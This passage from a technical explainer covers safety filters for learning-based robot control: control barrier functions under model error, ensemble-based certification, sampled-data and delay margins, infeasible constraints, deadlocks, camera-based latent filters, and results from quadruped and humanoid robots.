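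The method is meant to remove the resting points where a filtered robot gets stuck. Projection preserves the gradient along an obstacle, which the robot needs to learn which way to go around. In a test with five obstacles, the filter at first created three resting points that attracted the robot from nearby states. After training, none of the remaining resting points attracted it, and every simulated run reached the goal. The method currently applies only to linear systems with linear controllers, and the tests used a point robot that controls its velocity directly.

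### Choosing a design

Treating the filter as part of the environment is a sensible starting point for most projects. This works with filters that have no useful derivative, such as shields and switches to a fallback policy, and it needs no changes to the learning algorithm. With A2C, making the filter a policy layer only adds computation.

If the filter intervenes at most steps and the return stops improving, a penalty on corrections is worth trying. Engineers should compare several penalty weights by both the return and the number of interventions, especially if the best route runs close to obstacles. Markgraf and colleagues recommend the environment design without a penalty when a suitable weight is hard to find.

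A policy layer is more attractive when the algorithm's critic takes actions as input, as in TD3 and SAC, and when the filter has a formula that takes little compute to differentiate. With TD3, the layer should include a remedy from the start, either the penalty critic for tasks like balancing, where the best actions are well inside the safe set, or the per-sample loss for tasks that pull the machine towards the border.

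## Whether the guarantee survives model error and real hardware

Critics of certified learning object that its proofs apply to a model of the machine, not to the machine. The people who build filters accept this, and most of their recent work tries to account for the differences between the two. Each fix has a drawback, usually less free space, lower speed or more computing time, and sometimes a weaker guarantee.

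### Weaker brakes than the model assumes

Suppose a filter certifies the braking car for a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, but worn brakes deliver only 1.6. At 2 metres per second, the certified stopping distance is 1 metre, but the car needs 2²/(2 × 1.6) = 1.25 metres. If it starts braking as hard as it can with 1 metre left, it still hits the wall at √(4 − 2 × 1.6 × 1), or about 0.9 metres per second.

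As with the wet road in the earlier example, the usual remedy is to plan for the worst error within a stated bound. If the true motion is x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d, where the error d has a length of at most ε, the error can lower h' by at most ‖∇h‖ε. The filter then requires

L_f h + L_g h·u − ‖∇h‖ε ≥ −α(h)

Adding this term to an old certificate may not be enough. The car's brake error of up to 0.4 affects only its speed, so with h = x − v²/4 the error can lower h' by up to 0.2v. In the model, full braking only just keeps h from falling, so a moving car on the border of the safe set has no action that meets the stricter condition. The designer also has to shrink the set to the states where x − v²/3.2 is at least zero.

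At 20 metres per second, this adds 25 metres to the 100 that the car must leave to stop.

### Learning how wrong the model is

Engineers can reduce the margin by measuring the error. The filters described earlier measure it with a Gaussian process, whose margin narrows as data accumulates, or with an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement shows where the model is probably unreliable.

Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), used an ensemble to try to avoid every violation during training. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and repeats four steps:

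1. Collect data with noisy versions of the policy's actions. Execute a noisy action only if every network predicts that the next state will be inside the certified set. If none of the sampled actions passes, use the policy's own action.
2. Retrain the ensemble on all the data.
3. Train a barrier certificate h for the current policy.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it certified by h.

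The formula for h makes it positive at the starting state and negative in every failure state, whatever the network's weights are. Training therefore only has to establish that the policy never takes the robot out of the certified set. The algorithm searches the set for states whose worst predicted next state lies outside it, then adjusts h to remove them. As the networks' predictions become more similar, the certified set can grow, and the robot can explore further.

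Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables. The system had to go close to its limits to earn a high reward in three of them. CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task, while earlier methods had up to several hundred. SAC, which has no safety filter, earned more reward than CRABS on two of the tasks.

The safety argument assumes a calibrated model, one whose predicted range always contains the true next state. Luo and Ma approximated this range with the networks' average predictions, a few separate points that the true next state will almost never match. The search for bad states can also miss some. The absence of violations is therefore a good experimental result that the proof does not fully explain.

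### Ensembles inside a predictive filter

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) combines an ensemble of five networks with a predictive filter. Each network has its own tube of possible states around the planned path. The filter accepts a plan only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal set.

The method begins with 8,000 steps recorded under a simple safe controller, or less than three minutes of data on a robot that acts 50 times a second. The terminal set then grows during training. It is the smallest convex shape containing all the states from which the filter had found a plan some epochs earlier. Treating every state in this shape as safe is an educated guess, because safe states can surround an unsafe one.

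In simulations of a pendulum, a cart-pole, a robot arm and a drone, the filter allowed far fewer violations than most other methods but did not eliminate them. Adding a physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20% cut the remaining violations about tenfold, leaving none for the pendulum and almost none for the drone. Even a rough physical model can help in states that the data doesn't cover, so it is often worth writing one down.

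The filter is conservative because one inaccurate network can block an action that is safe according to the other four. It is also slow, since the computation grows with the cube of the number of planned steps. Gronauer and colleagues therefore used at most 20 neurons per hidden layer and constrained at most two state variables. They left tests on real robots to future work.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

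Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Their filter learns to avoid both failures and state-action pairs for which the ensemble's prediction is too uncertain. It trains entirely inside the learned model, so its mistakes during training do no damage. The filtered policy then collects new data, which improves the model and lets the next version of the filter allow more actions.

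The filter outputs a vector in the action space. The vector's direction shows which side of the action range is safe, and its length sets how much of the range to forbid. For a single action between −1 and 1, an output of 0.75 allows only actions of 0.5 or more, while an output close to zero allows nearly all actions. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain, and a large penalty when the system leaves the region where both hold. A small penalty on long vectors discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

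On a cart-pole task with a goal at the edge of the permitted range, the method failed at most once in each of ten runs. On both the cart-pole and the walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. An unfiltered method that also learned a model earned more reward than it did on both tasks. The walker's reward stopped improving early, probably because the region where the model's uncertainty is low expands slowly when there are many state variables.

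Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety in the model carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. They also assume noise with no upper limit, so even their ideal filter would guarantee safety only with high probability and for a limited time.

### Acting ten times a second

The continuous-time barrier condition assumes that the filter updates its action at every instant, but a computer holds each action until the next update. Suppose a robot at distance x from a wall moves towards the wall at speed u, so that x' = −u, and the filter requires u ≤ 15x. In continuous time, even at the maximum allowed speed, the distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−15t) and never reaches zero. But if the filter updates every 0.1 seconds, a robot 0.1 metres from the wall may choose 1.5 metres per second. It would travel 0.15 metres before the next update, so it hits the wall two-thirds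 of the way through the step.

For this robot, lowering a in the limit u ≤ ax is enough. With a time step T, each step multiplies the distance by at least 1 − aT, so the robot stays safe if a is at most 1/T, which is 10 here.

In more complicated systems, h can fall below zero between two updates even if it is positive at both. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) explains that meeting the barrier condition only at the updates is therefore not enough for safety, and adds a margin to the condition. A larger margin requires a stronger action, so the designer wants the smallest margin that still keeps h from falling below zero between updates.

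*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives a simple formula for such a margin. In its plainest form, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state) + δ

where the next state is the one at the following update. The margin δ must be at least the steepest slope of h, times the highest speed at which the state can change, times T. This is the furthest that h could fall within one step. For the robot, the slope is 1 and the top speed is 1.5 metres per second, so δ is 0.15 metres. With η = 0.5, the filter brings the robot to a halt 0.3 metres from the wall, where losing half of h and adding 0.15 leaves it unchanged. Updating twice as often would halve that distance.

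This version guarantees safety between updates as well. But the filter has to predict the state a whole step ahead, and in most nonlinear systems that prediction is not linear in the action. The filter may then have to solve a harder problem than a small quadratic program.

Designers can also leave room for a small error. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if holding the action causes a small enough error, the system stays inside a slightly enlarged safe set. If the designer makes the failure set a few centimetres larger than the real obstacle, the robot can still avoid touching the obstacle.

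Delays also require a larger safety margin. At 2 metres per second, a car whose brakes respond 0.1 seconds late travels another 0.2 metres before it starts to slow down. A fallback controller also has to hold each action until its next update. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore recomputes the safe set for the fallback controller as it runs on the computer.

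### When no action is safe

A filter may have no action that satisfies all its constraints, either because the machine has been pushed out of the safe set or because two constraints conflict. Suppose a robot can move only left or right, and two people, one on each side and each 0.2 metres away, are walking towards it at 0.5 metres per second. With α(h) = h, the barrier for the person on the left requires the robot to move right at 0.3 metres per second or faster. The barrier for the person on the right requires it to move left at least that fast, so no velocity satisfies both.

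The common remedy is to let the filter break a constraint at a price. It chooses an action u and a slack variable s ≥ 0 for each constraint to minimise

‖u − u_RL‖² + p(s₁² + s₂²)

and each barrier condition becomes L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −α(h) − s. This problem always has a solution, but the filter no longer guarantees safety. If the policy wants to move right at 1 metre per second and p is 10, the robot moves right at about 0.05 metres per second. If p is 1, it moves at 0.35, towards a person who is already too close. The designer is again weighing safety against the task, as with a penalty in the reward.

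Slack can also weaken a filter even when a safe action exists. Suppose the only constraint is u ≤ 0 and the policy proposes u = 1. With a weight of p = 10 on the squared slack, the filter outputs about 0.09, because squaring makes the penalty for a small violation tiny. With a large enough penalty on the slack s itself, the filter violates the constraint only when no action satisfies it.

Predictive filters have the same difficulty. The ensemble filter of Gronauer and colleagues usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case, on the robot arm, it failed in about 39%. When it fails, the filter follows the rest of its last valid plan. If it still can't find a new plan when that one runs out, it replaces the hard limits with large penalties for breaking them.

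*FAITH* uses one learned filter for both situations. When no action is acceptable, the training penalty described earlier applies to every action, so a high penalty weight λ leads the filter to the one with the least predicted harm. If the filter minimised its objective perfectly, the predicted harm would exceed the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the width of the action range.

*FAITH* tested this on a simulated humanoid that was pushed while near an area it had to stay out of. The robot stayed out in 21.5% of trials without a filter, 85.5% with the learned filter, and 84.5% with the best simplified barrier. In trials where every method failed, the robot intruded about 40% less deeply with the learned filter than without a filter. It achieved this partly by giving up its balance and falling away from the area, so its average task reward dropped from 123 to 80.

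### Safe but stuck

A filter can also leave a robot stuck short of its goal, as in the earlier example of the long wall. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (2, 0). When the robot is at (x, y), the policy proposes the velocity (−x, −ky), where k sets how strongly it corrects sideways errors. At (3, 0), on the far edge of the obstacle, the proposal is (−3, 0), which points straight at the obstacle's centre. The filter removes all of this velocity, so the robot stops.

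Whether the robot stays there depends on k. At a small angle φ around the obstacle from that point, the robot slides away at a speed of about (3 − k)φ. With k = 1, a slight nudge sends it around the obstacle to the goal, but with k = 4 the speed is negative, so it slides back and remains stuck.

According to Chen and colleagues, a filtered linear controller always leaves at least one of these resting points when there is a single round obstacle, for the topological reason that the obstacle makes a hole in the safe set. The best possible result is one unstable resting point, like the one at k = 1. When the robot instead had to stay inside a disc, the safe set had no hole. The filter at first created two resting points on the edge of the disc, one of which attracted the robot, but the joint tuning described earlier removed both.

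That tuning covers only linear systems so far, so engineers working on a complicated robot might instead add a planner that detects when the robot has stopped making progress and picks another route.

### When the state comes from a camera

Filters usually treat the current state as known, but a real machine has to estimate it. If a distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the designer can subtract 0.2 metres from the measured distance, which gives up that much usable space. This doesn't work for a failure that nobody can express as a distance, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Kushwaha and Biron name systems with many variables or incomplete observations as the main obstacle to wider use of Lyapunov and barrier methods.

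Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced latent safety filters in 2025. These filters work directly from camera images. A neural network called a world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and learns to predict how actions will change it. A classifier learns from labelled examples which latent states count as failures. Reinforcement learning then estimates a safety value function over the latent states, just as other filters do over positions and speeds. The researchers used such a filter to keep a real robot arm from spilling a bag's contents.

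This extends filtering to hazards that can't be written as a formula, but the certificate depends on a learned model of the world and a learned definition of failure, and neither has a proven error bound. The world model may confidently predict a safe outcome in situations absent from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy later made the filter avoid latent states where the world model is uncertain, much as Eisele and colleagues do. That helps with unfamiliar scenes but not with missing information. For example, a closed cup looks the same whether it is full or empty, so an image alone can't show whether tipping it is dangerous.

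### Failure rates on new maps

Cinun and Hu tested SAFTER, their filter for a four-legged robot, outside its training maps. In simulation, they used three new maps with fixed obstacles. The first had more obstacles than the training maps, the second had narrower passages, and the third had even tighter gaps and obstacles of new shapes and sizes. They counted a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall as a failure.

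| Method | Training maps, filter off | Training maps, filter on | First new map | Second new map | Third new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 4.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |
| CBF-RL | 9.8% | 9.3% | 25.2% | 36.6% | 53.6% |
| Filter that checks only the present state | 20.7% | 8.0% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 66.2% |
| SAC with no filter | Not reported | No filter | 65.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |

On the new maps, the first three methods ran only with their filters on, so only the training-map results compare the same policy with and without its filter. SAC is a different policy, so its higher failure rates on the new maps reflect differences in training as well as the missing filter.

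SAFTER's filter works from live laser readings and doesn't use the training maps, so if all its assumptions held, it should prevent collisions on any map with fixed obstacles, whatever the policy proposed. The assumptions did not all hold on the third map, where safety still depended heavily on the policy. The two changes to SAFTER's training described earlier left the filter's calculation unchanged, yet one cut the failure rate on this map to 20.6% and the other raised it to 93.8%.

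Cinun and Hu list several gaps between their theorem and the robot:

- The theorem assumes continuous updates, but the filter runs ten times a second.
- The filter checks the stopping manoeuvre only every 0.2 seconds. At 2 metres per second, the robot's top speed, it would travel about 20 centimetres before the first check.
- The software cuts off commands that exceed the robot's limits, and the shortened command may not satisfy the barrier condition.
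- The legs may not follow the commanded speed exactly.
- The laser can miss hidden obstacles and give noisy readings.

The guarantee also doesn't cover tight spaces. The certificate requires the robot to finish its stopping manoeuvre with no obstacle inside an ellipse about 2.4 metres long and 2 metres wide. The robot is only 70 centimetres long and 31 centimetres wide, so it may fit easily in a passage less than 2 metres across, but the theorem's conditions can't hold there.

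### Results on real robots

Cinun and Hu also ran SAFTER on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with 30 trials on each of two obstacle layouts. It reached the goal in 22 trials on the first layout and 23 on the second. The best competing methods succeeded in 19 and 5, and SAC without a filter in 3 and 0. SAFTER was clearly better on the second layout, but its three-trial lead on the first could be chance. Cinun and Hu report only successes on the real robot, so the remaining trials may include timeouts as well as collisions. They also don't report hardware trials of SAFTER's own policy with the filter off.

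*FAITH* ran its policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with boxes standing in for a person. After a light push, the robot recovered its balance and stayed clear of the boxes. After a stronger push, it fell away from the boxes, onto its legs and torso. These were demonstrations, and the paper reports no failure rates or measurements of how sensor noise and delays affected the filter. CBF-RL's trials on the same type of robot also gave no failure rates.

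The H1 humanoid test described earlier does compare filtered and unfiltered control. The filter prevented more than nine in ten violations, but not all.
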